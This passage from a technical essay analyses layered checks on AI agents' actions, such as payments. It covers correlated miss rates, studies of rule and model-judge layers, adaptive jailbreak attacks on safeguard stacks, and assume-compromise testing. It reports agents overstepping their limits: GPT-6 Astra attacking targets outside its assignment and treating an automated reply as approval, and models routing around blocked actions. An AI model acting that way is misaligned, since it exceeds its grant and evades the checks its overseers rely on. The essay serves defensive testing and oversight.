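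### The rate that matters is conditional

Let *A* be the event that the first layer misses an unauthorised effect, and *B* the event that the second layer misses it. The joint miss rate is

$$P(A\cap B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A),$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the second layer's miss rate on the effects that the first has already missed. This holds for any two layers. It reduces to the simple product $P(A)\,P(B)$ only if $P(B\mid A)=P(B)$, meaning that the effects that got past the first layer are no harder for the second than any others.

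With two layers that each miss 10%, the joint rate can be anywhere between zero and 10%. It is zero if they never miss the same payment, and 10% if they always do. The second layer lowers the miss rate by

$$P(A)\,\bigl(1-P(B\mid A)\bigr).$$

As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer adds protection whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. Correlated misses make the second layer less valuable, but it still helps unless it misses everything the first misses.

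### Some payments are hard for every check

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programs written by separate teams fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published the year before, explains how this can happen without any contact between the teams. Its premise is that some inputs are more likely than others to make a program fail.

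Applied to payments, let θ(*x*) be the chance that a check fails to stop the bad payment *x*, if a team builds the check by a given method. Two teams that work separately both miss *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all bad payments, the joint miss rate is

$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the product. The variance is zero only if all bad payments are equally hard to detect, so in practice the joint rate is higher than the product.

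For example, suppose 90% of bad payments are easy and each check misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each check misses 55%. Each check then misses 10% overall. Together they miss

$$0.9\times 0.05^2+0.1\times 0.55^2=0.0325,$$

or 3.25%, although nobody copied anybody's work. In the extreme case, the checks always miss the hard payments and never miss the easy ones. The joint miss rate is then the full 10%, and the second check adds nothing.

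When several versions of a program vote, they can do worse than one version, because the majority vote is usually wrong on inputs that most versions get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which several versions are better than one. Checks that can each block a payment on their own avoid this problem, because adding a check can't let more bad payments through unless it interferes with the others.

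Building the second check by a different method can help. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extend the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance:

$$E[\theta_1\theta_2]=E[\theta_1]\,E[\theta_2]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

If payments that are hard for one check tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer payments than independent checks would. In the example, if the 10% of payments that are hard for one check don't overlap with the 10% that are hard for the other, the joint miss rate falls from 3.25% to 0.75%.

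A firm can't get its own joint miss rate from either model, because both describe an average over randomly chosen pairs, not a particular pair (Popov and Strigini, 1998, *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*). According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the parameters that would show how much worse a system is than it would be if its parts failed independently are also difficult to estimate.

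### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simpler way to allow for common-cause failures. The beta factor, β, is the share of a layer's failures that have a cause in common with the other layers' failures. For two similar layers that each miss a share *p*, the joint miss rate is roughly

$$\beta p+(1-\beta)^2p^2.$$

If *p* is 10% and β is 10%, the joint rate is 1.8%, compared with a product of 1%. If better engineering reduces *p* to 1% and leaves β unchanged, the joint rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the product. Shared causes therefore account for a larger share of the joint rate as the layers improve.

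Zio (2025) gives an extreme example in a lecture on dependent failures. If fifteen components in parallel each fail independently with probability 0.2, the probability that all of them fail is about 3 in 100 billion. But if they share a power supply that fails with probability 1 in 100,000, the system is no more reliable than the power supply.

Engineers often estimate β from a scored checklist about a system's design and operation, because joint failures are too rare to count. But checks on agents make enough decisions that researchers can count joint misses directly.

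### One rule layer and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this for 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as commands that delete data or send out credentials. The test set labels 560 of them as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as deserving a warning. It has three parts:

- 300 actions from the benchmark used to tune the rules.
- 630 that the same project's team wrote later. The team sometimes added a rule after one of these revealed a gap.
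- 189 about cloud services, databases and software supply chains, which the rules were not designed for.

The rule layer came from AgentTrust, Yang's own system for checking agents' actions. It compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four layers were the language models GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, each acting as a judge. Each judge received the action's type, tool, content and parameters, but not the written description, which often gave away the answer.

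The table gives the results for two pairs on the 560 actions to block. It counts referral to a human reviewer as a catch.

| Pair | Misses by each layer alone | Product of the two rates | Both missed | Opus's miss rate on what the first layer missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 75 (13.4%) and 59 (10.5%) | 1.4% | 7 (1.3%) | 9% |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 (10.5%) and 59 (10.5%) | 1.1% | 29 (5.2%) | 49% |

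Opus is the second layer in both pairs, with the same overall miss rate. It caught 68 of the 75 actions that the rules missed, but only 30 of the 59 that Haiku missed. In terms of the beta factor, the two judges, Haiku and Opus, behave as if nearly half of their misses had a common cause.

To compare pairs whose layers differ in accuracy, Yang defines a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. Let *g* be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. The measure is the number *n* of independent layers, each with miss rate *g*, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Solving $g^n=P_{\text{joint}}$ gives

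$$n_{\text{mult}}=\frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}.$$

For the rules and Opus, *g* is 0.119, and for the two judges it is 0.105:

$$\frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119}\approx 2.06,\qquad \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.105}\approx 1.32.$$

The rules and Opus together are worth about two independent layers (95% interval 1.72 to 2.48), and the two judges together about one and a third (1.16 to 1.49). A value slightly above 2 means the pair had slightly fewer joint misses than expected from multiplying their miss rates, which here could easily be chance.

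The measure's minimum depends on the layers, because the joint miss rate can't exceed that of the more accurate layer. The minimum is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rules and Opus. It rises quickly when the layers differ a lot in accuracy, and a high value of the measure is then weak evidence of independence.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. The rules with any one judge scored 1.80 to 2.13, and any two judges scored 1.21 to 1.57. Pairs of judges from different companies weren't clearly better. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek and recorded which model answered each call, pairs of the DeepSeek judge and another judge scored 1.31 to 1.43.

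These results don't prove that the rules and the judges miss independently. Yang set a standard for independence before collecting the new judges' verdicts, and none of the rule pairs met it, mostly because joint misses were too few to rule out a moderate association. The two kinds of pair also differ clearly only in the pooled data. Within each of the three parts, most of the intervals overlap.

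When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, the pattern held but the individual miss rates changed a lot. The newer Sonnet had missed 95 of the 560 actions, while the older one missed 21. Opus missed 72 in one collection and 48 in an earlier one recorded as using the same version. So a firm that multiplies miss rates from last quarter's test may be using the wrong numbers, even if its layers are independent.

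### Accurate layers that add little

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus together missed 26 of the 560 actions, only three fewer than Haiku and Opus without Sonnet. Yang tried several additions to this group of three:

| Layer added | Its miss rate alone | How many of the 26 it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 13.4% | 22 |
| The same rules plus a pack for cloud services | 10.0% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 21, including 8 it refers to a human |
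| A list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 alone missed about a tenth as many actions as the rules did, but it added slightly less as a second layer. The cloud pack removed a quarter of the rule layer's misses but caught none of the 26, because the judges had already caught every action the pack could have caught.

A layer's overall accuracy is averaged over all unauthorised actions, but the layer adds protection only when it catches one of the few that the other layers miss. Someone improving a layer will often start with the obvious cases, which another layer probably catches already. The firm would make this mistake if it added a gateway rule against payments to a well-known fraudster's account, because the comparison with the register already blocks them.

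Using a different method isn't enough by itself either. The list of 50 patterns works differently from the judges, but it matches so few actions that it hardly helps.

### When the rules don't cover the subject

The 174 rules missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked in each of the first two parts of the test set. In the third part they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. A pattern can catch only the kinds of action someone thought to describe, and the default rules were not written for cloud services. The rules had been tuned or patched on the first two parts, so their results there were bound to be better.

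A rule layer that misses 53% of actions roughly halves the misses of an independent judge. That may be worth having, but it is much smaller than the sixteenfold reduction that a 6% miss rate would imply.

The checks did even worse on 558 risky shell scripts collected by an outside team. If referrals count as misses, the rules missed 77% of the scripts and the judges missed 60% to 73%. The rule pairs were about midway between complete overlap and independence, while the judge pairs were much closer to complete overlap. So the near-independence in the main results doesn't hold for every kind of action.

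Yang tested only rules that match text patterns, but the firm's gateway compares account numbers with the register. The figure of 2.06 may therefore not hold for a judge paired with that gateway, and the firm would have to measure that pair itself.

### Why the judges miss the same actions

Two judges might miss the same action because it is difficult for any check to recognise, or because language models share a weakness. A different kind of model could compensate for a shared weakness, but if the action's text doesn't contain enough information, every judge that reads only the text will struggle to recognise it.

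Yang tried to separate these causes by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many other layers missed it. Difficulty accounted for 54% of the excess joint misses when measured using the other two judges, and 32% when the measure also included the rule layer. Counting referrals as misses raised the highest estimate to 62%. The data don't show which measure is right, because the only evidence that an action is difficult is that some layer missed it.

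Yang also tested whether disguised commands fool several judges at once. If anything, the judges were less likely to miss these commands together, though this finding rests on very few joint misses. The result makes it less plausible that the judges share this weakness, but they could still share many others.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem with their chat safeguards. Differences in how easily a model produces various kinds of harmful answers accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards on one model and 34% on another. A firm therefore can't assume that the share found in another study applies to its own system.

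### An attacker who adapts

The actions in Yang's study came from authored test cases, and no attacker tried to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and use the action's text to influence the judges. The average rate at which both layers miss an action is therefore weak evidence of how well they would stop someone who looks specifically for actions that both miss.

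Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers, though in a different setting. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023, with seven safeguards, then ran an automated search that took those safeguards into account to find prompts that would get harmful answers. They also attacked each safeguard separately, so they could compare the full stack's results with a prediction based on the individual results.

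| Stack | Success rate predicted from the parts | Success rate against the stack | Success rate against its best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The middle-layer probe and the priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |

The guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, provided nearly all of the protection. Without it, six safeguards together improved on the best single one by less than half as much as predicted. The pair in the last row, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and an instruction to refuse harmful requests, was no better than its stronger member alone. The same was true of the other three pairs that were attacked.

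Even the guard model's strength depended on the attacker. A second attack, which needed far fewer resources, succeeded against it 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the main attack. The safeguards tested here control what a chatbot writes, so the percentages don't transfer to payments. But a stack can clearly contain several layers that add nothing against the attacker it faces, and you can't tell that by counting them.

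### False blocks add up

An unauthorised payment has to get past every layer, but one layer is enough to stop a legitimate payment. If two layers wrongly block shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of legitimate payments independently, together they block

$$1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

If three layers each wrongly block 2% of legitimate payments independently, together they block 5.9%. The total is lower when the layers block the same payments. In Yang's study, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Both flagged six of the same actions, so together they flagged 28, or 11%, compared with 7% for either alone. All six were ordinary commands that look like data theft or probing.

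A second layer's false blocks also become harder to justify as the first layer improves. Suppose the firm makes 10,000 payments a year, ten of them unauthorised, and its first check misses one of the ten. A second check that wrongly blocks 2% of payments will stop about 200 legitimate ones a year. If it performs like Opus behind Haiku, it prevents one bad payment every two years, or one for about every 400 false blocks. If it performs like Opus behind the rules, it prevents one for about every 220. At five minutes of staff time per false block, that is roughly 33 hours or 18 hours per bad payment prevented. Many firms would accept that much work to stop a bad payment of 50,000 euros, but not one of 50 euros.

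Most of the added delay comes from model judges. Running them at the same time limits the delay to that of the slowest one, but the firm still pays for all of them. Layers that fail closed also add to outages. If three such layers are each down 0.5% of the time, at different times, payments stop about 1.5% of the time.

Every layer also needs upkeep. When the firm changes banks, somebody has to update the hook, the gateway and the judge's instructions, and a mistake in any of them blocks payments. Model judges can also change without the firm doing anything. An older model than the one requested answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to the Opus judge. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call.

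### Complexity and complacency

One objection to layers is that they make a system too complex to predict, and there is some direct evidence for this. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave 100 harmless prompts to each of their seven safeguards separately. Individual refusal rates ranged from 8%, the same as the unprotected model's, to 39%. Between them, the safeguards refused 60 different prompts. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

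They attribute the extra refusals to interactions between safeguards. Some safeguards change what the model receives, so later ones respond to input they would never have seen alone. A check that only allows or refuses a payment can't interfere with others in this way. Kairos, which gives the agent stand-in results while it holds an effect, could interfere if another check relied on those results. A firm can avoid much of this interference by having every layer check the same original order and allowing none of them to change it.

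Another objection is that people take less care when they know a second layer will catch their mistakes. Two of the older cases support this, although neither is a controlled comparison. The MIT programmers left out their own check of transferred files because the network already checked each packet. The Therac-20's interlocks hid a software error, and its manufacturer then built a machine with the same error and fewer interlocks.

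As long as the layers don't interfere with each other, their joint miss rate can't exceed that of the better one, which limits the damage complacency can do. If staff neglected Haiku until it caught nothing, Opus would still miss only 10.5%, the same as Haiku alone before the firm added a second layer. But if the firm adds a weak second layer, such as the list of 50 forbidden patterns, and then lets its judge deteriorate because there are now two layers, it could miss as many as 86% of unauthorised actions.

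## How to test a stack when the upstream rules have failed

A firm might test its payment checks by emailing hostile invoices to the assistant and counting the bad payments that reach a test account. If none do, the firm still doesn't know which layer stopped them. The model may have refused every invoice, so the gateway never received a bad order. In that case, the result would have been the same with the gateway switched off.

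*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) tests a program that stands between an agent and its tools and checks each call. In preliminary runs with agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, no attack succeeded, with or without the checking program and with or without safety instructions in the prompt, because the models refused to propose the harmful calls. The runs therefore gave no evidence that the checking program was useful.

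### Sending bad actions straight to the check

The alternative is assume-compromise testing, which assumes the agent has already failed. A test program replaces the agent and sends unauthorised tool calls to the check, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone could persuade a model to make them. The assumption is realistic. In a brief manual test by Fokou, a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files, and a tampered `pay` produces bad orders whatever the model does.

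Assume-compromise testing also exposes the check to far more bad actions. Suppose an upstream rule misses 1% of bad actions. If the firm makes 10,000 hostile attempts through the whole system, only about 100 reach the check, whereas all 10,000 reach it if a test program sends them there directly.

End-to-end attempts can be expensive too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million and test the last check 100 times. By comparison, Parallax's fixed rules take less than a millisecond to decide a call.

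In Fokou's test, the default version of the checking program blocked 277 of 280 bad calls and none of the 50 legitimate ones. Fokou ran this test after adding rules to close gaps in an earlier version, along with 17 patterns for typical attacks. The results therefore show that the rules can cover attacks their author already knew about. To estimate performance on new attacks, a tester has to stop changing the rules and then collect fresh cases. Performance on known and fresh cases can differ greatly, as it did for Yang's rules on the cases about cloud services and databases.

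If the test program sends orders only to the gateway, it can't detect whether a script on the assistant's machine could reach the bank another way. The firm should therefore run the program on the assistant's own machine, with the assistant's credentials and network access, as well as at the gateway's input.

Some checks also need a history. To test the daily limit, for example, the test program has to make earlier payments first.

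### The actions that get past an upstream rule

The bad actions that get past an upstream rule are a biased sample, and they may be the ones the check is most likely to miss. An assume-compromise test that uses ordinary cases won't show whether the check misses them.

Suppose an upstream rule misses 10% of bad actions and the check misses 5%. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.5%. But suppose the check misses 40% of the actions that got past the upstream rule. Out of 10,000 bad actions, the results are then:

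| | Bad actions | The check stops | The check misses | Check's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the upstream rule | 9,000 | 8,900 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Missed by the upstream rule | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

With both layers working, 400 bad actions get through, so the joint miss rate is 4%, eight times the product.

The assume-compromise result of 5% is the right figure when the upstream rule has failed completely. It is also an upper limit for the two layers together, as long as they don't interfere with each other. The error is multiplying it by the upstream rule's miss rate.

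To measure the 40%, the firm needs actions that got past the upstream rule. It can run hostile attempts end to end, record every bad action that the upstream rule lets through, and replay the recordings against the check. In this example, 10,000 attempts produce 1,000 recordings. With a very good upstream rule, they might produce only ten, which would give a rough estimate. A less well-trained model would supply more bad actions, but they may differ from a better model's.

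People who write test sets also select cases, often for good reasons. The material on cloud services and databases in Yang's study started as 224 cases. An independent annotator relabelled all of them and disagreed with the original label on 31. The final set leaves those 31 out, so its labels are more reliable. But actions that people disagree about are probably among the hardest for a check, and the set can't measure how often a check gets them wrong.

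### What zero failures support

Suppose the check stops all of *n* bad actions. Its true miss rate *p* may still be above zero. If each action is an independent trial, the probability of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true rate were higher than this, the test would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time.

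| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 280 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The Parallax test had three misses in 280 trials, so its bound is just under 3%.

The same arithmetic applies to false blocks. Parallax blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, which is compatible with a false-block rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, an assistant with 300 effects a day could have 17 of them falsely blocked.

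In the end-to-end test, 100 of the 10,000 attempts reach the check. If no bad payments result, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% for the whole system and 3% for the check on the kind of action that got past the upstream rule. The 0.03% bound no longer applies if the upstream rule stops working.

The trials also have to be a fair sample of the actions the firm is worried about. Sending the same bad order to a fixed rule 3,000 times amounts to one trial, since the rule always gives the same answer. Sending 3,000 orders that differ only in the account number is hardly better. A model judge can give different answers to the same order, so repeating the order measures how much its answers vary, but it doesn't test any new kinds of order.

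### A test protocol

The firm needs a copy of its system connected to a simulated bank, with no route to real accounts. This matters because the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened in tests without the usual safeguards.

The firm also has to write down the grant before the test. In AISI's incident, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but OpenAI points out that the instructions didn't cover how the agents could use the open internet. If the grant is unclear, testers have to decide afterwards which actions were violations. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving each task an explicit grant and writing separate rules for checking the recorded effects, so that any authorised way of completing the task counts as correct.

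The test then has six steps:

1. List every route to each protected effect. For payments, this includes `pay`, scripts, the program that resends failed orders overnight, and any company card the assistant can use.
2. Confirm that the check runs on each route. Send a small, recognisable order by every route and look for it in the records of both the gateway and the simulated bank. If an order appears at the bank but not at the gateway, there is a way around the check.
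3. Disable the upstream layers one at a time and then all together. Take the three conditions out of the system prompt, switch off the mail filter, and finally replace the model with a program that sends bad orders.
4. Inject faults into the tools and into the check itself.
5. Score the final state of the simulated bank, not the transcript or the check's own log.
6. Run legitimate work through the same configurations and count how much of it finishes.

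Even specialists overlook routes around their defences. AISI worked with a security firm to build its simulated company network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. But according to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that were supposed to be in the way.

The third step requires switching layers off, even if there is a record of which layer stopped each attack. In Fokou's record of 280 blocked attacks, the fixed rules and the classifiers stopped 206, and a model evaluator or a person stopped the other 74. Those 74 are more than a quarter of the total, so the record doesn't support Fokou's conclusion that the system stays safe with only the first two layers. The model evaluator also has a default limit of 100 decisions a day. A run with the evaluator switched off would show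 what happens to those 74 attacks once the limit is reached.

Weaknesses that seem harmless separately can matter in combination. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, the whole chain worked about half the time.

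### Faults to inject

Ordinary test runs seldom include a lost reply, two simultaneous orders or an approval that somebody withdraws halfway through. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend introducing such events deliberately. For the invoice assistant, the faults might include these:

| Fault | Correct result at the simulated bank |
|---|---|
| `pay` changes the account number after the model's call | No payment |
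| The bank executes an order but its reply gets lost | One payment, however often the assistant retries |
| Two assistants each order 3,000 euros for one supplier at the same moment | One payment |
| The accountant withdraws an approval while the gateway holds the order | No payment |
| The register doesn't answer | No payment |
| The gateway crashes | No new payments, but cancellations go through |
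| The human reviewer never replies | No payment |

Testers should wait until the overnight program has run before they read the results. The gateway may refuse an order at noon and log the refusal correctly, while another program keeps the order in a queue and sends it at midnight.

The sixth step prevents a check that blocks everything from getting a perfect score. The strictest version of Parallax blocked all 280 attacks, but it also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. The legitimate work in the test should include awkward cases, such as a new supplier's first invoice or a change of bank account that staff have verified by phone. Tasks where the check should make no difference are also useful, like the retail tasks that Reddy and colleagues used, whose tools already enforced their own conditions.

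### Nine hundred attacks, divided by layer

A test program that sends a fixed list of orders doesn't react to a refusal, so the firm also needs runs with a live agent. Those runs are more informative if the testers can see which layer decided each outcome. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) recorded all traffic between agent programs and their models for this purpose. The study ran each combination of three agent programs, five models and three attacks 20 times. The attacks arrived as messages from another agent.

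| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started and then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's program blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack reached its goal | 243 | 27.0% |

The restrictions in the agent programs had to deal with only the 325 attacks in the last two rows, and they stopped 82 of them, or 25%. The models stopped most of the attacks that failed. If a new attack got past the models more often, the programs would stop few of the additional attempts. A conventional test would not show this, because it would report only the last row, and a reader might conclude that the defences work 73% of the time.

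The restrictions did much better in one configuration. In one attack, the model Kimi K2.7 Code complied at least partly with the malicious request in all 20 runs inside the agent program OpenClaw, but the attack never reached its goal. Han attributes this to OpenClaw's restrictions. The same attack on the same model succeeded in 35% of runs in a second program, Hermes, and in every run in Claude Code. Someone who looked only at the model's behaviour would have expected the attack to succeed in OpenClaw too.

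This is good evidence that a layer outside the model can stop an attack after the model has complied. It doesn't show that OpenClaw is secure, because zero successes in 20 runs is compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, and attacks on OpenClaw succeeded in 24% of runs across the whole study.

The recordings also help explain why the programs' restrictions stopped so few attacks. When a restriction blocked one route, the model often tried to get the same result by another route that the restriction didn't cover. Blocking worked only if the restrictions covered every equivalent route, which is another reason to start the protocol with a list of routes.

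Another experiment shows how much an end-to-end score can depend on upstream text. Hermes adds a note to messages from other agents, warning the model not to trust them. With the note, one attack on one model failed in all 20 runs. After Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs. A tester who kept the note would have recorded a perfect score without learning that it depended on the warning.

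The study's only author, Han, chose the attacks to produce a mixture of outcomes, so the 27% doesn't estimate how often real attacks succeed. A language model classified the outcome of each of the 900 runs twice, and a person settled the 94 where the two judgements differed or one was inconclusive. A payment test can avoid most of this work, because the simulated bank's records show whether money moved.

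### How much a newer model can leave for later checks

A check that worked well behind last year's model may have to catch more bad actions from this year's. On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of OpenAI models in a simulated environment. It switched off one important upstream safeguard, the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity. It then counted the runs in which a model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, by tampering with software that others would install.

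GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

These figures indicate how much the downstream checks would have to stop. Suppose a gateway at the network exit misses 5% of such attacks. Over 1,000 runs, about three attacks by Sol and about 15 by Astra would get past the same gateway. This assumes that the gateway misses the same share of both models' attacks, which is optimistic if the newer model is also better at avoiding it.

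Improvement in one area doesn't guarantee improvement in another. In OpenAI's tests of workplace applications, Astra made unauthorised transactions much less often than Sol, but in AISI's simulation Astra, the newer model, exceeded its assignment more often. A firm that relied on OpenAI's results when it upgraded would not have expected this, so it should repeat its own test whenever it changes the model.

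Clearer instructions weren't enough either. AISI rewrote the assignment to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

The results don't describe the released product, because OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. But someone designing the layer that has to work when the classifiers fail needs a figure measured without those classifiers. AISI also warns that the models may have behaved differently if they noticed signs of a simulation.

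### Whether a referral counts as a catch

In the same simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Test results can therefore depend on what replies in place of a human.

Many checks can refer an action to a person, so the tester has to decide whether to score a referral as stopping the action. Changing this choice reversed five conclusions in Yang's study of layered checks. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, referred 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses.

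The way referrals were counted also changed the comparison between kinds of layer. Yang added either the fixed rules or the remaining judge to each possible group of three model judges. Over the four groups, with referrals counted as catches, the rules caught 31 actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 21. With referrals counted as misses, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge 22. In all five reversals, counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that referred the most.

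Neither way of counting is correct in general, because the answer depends on the reviewer. If reviewers approve a share *r* of the bad actions that reach them, the judge and the reviewers together miss

$$1.4\%+r\times 8.4\%.$$

With *r* at 20%, that comes to about 3.1%. Yang had no data on reviewers. Fokou's test included a human step, but a script supplied the reviewer's answer. The test therefore showed that a decision takes effect, but not whether a person would make the right one.

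The firm should report refusals, referrals and releases separately. It can then estimate *r* by occasionally adding known bad orders to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they approve. These orders must go only to the simulated bank, in case a reviewer approves one.

Unrecorded changes of model can also alter conclusions. In Yang's study, the batches that an older version of Claude Opus answered were concentrated in one part of the test set, so comparing that part with the others would have partly meant comparing two models. This discovery overturned an analysis rule that Yang had fixed in advance. Some of the older verdicts have no record of the model version, so nobody can find out whether the same thing happened there. A firm can avoid this by storing the model name returned with each decision and repeating the test when the name changes.

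### Counting the effects that remain possible

Good results on fixed test cases do not show that a stack will withstand attackers who adapt. Yang notes that such attackers have defeated published defences against prompt injection. One response is Zhou and Zhang's proposal that tests count the unauthorised effects the controls would still allow, as well as those observed.

There are endlessly many possible payments, so the firm has to group them, for example by route and by the condition they would break. Suppose the gateway holds the credential for new orders, but the program that resends orders overnight has an old credential of its own, which a script can also read:

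| Route | Payee not on the list | Account not on file | Over the daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay`, through the gateway | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A script with the old credential | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The overnight program | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The assistant may work for a year without making an unauthorised payment, so the observed count of violations is zero, but six violations are possible. If the firm cancels the old credential and sends the overnight orders through the gateway, the number of possible violations falls to zero. The observed count doesn't change, so a test that used only observed violations would show no benefit from the repair.

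This count gives a one-euro breach of the daily limit the same weight as a transfer of 50,000 euros to a stranger, so the firm should also record how much each open route could cost. The table also omits any route that nobody knows about, like the one through AISI's misconfigured router. The firm may discover such a route only when a live agent or a hired attacker uses it.
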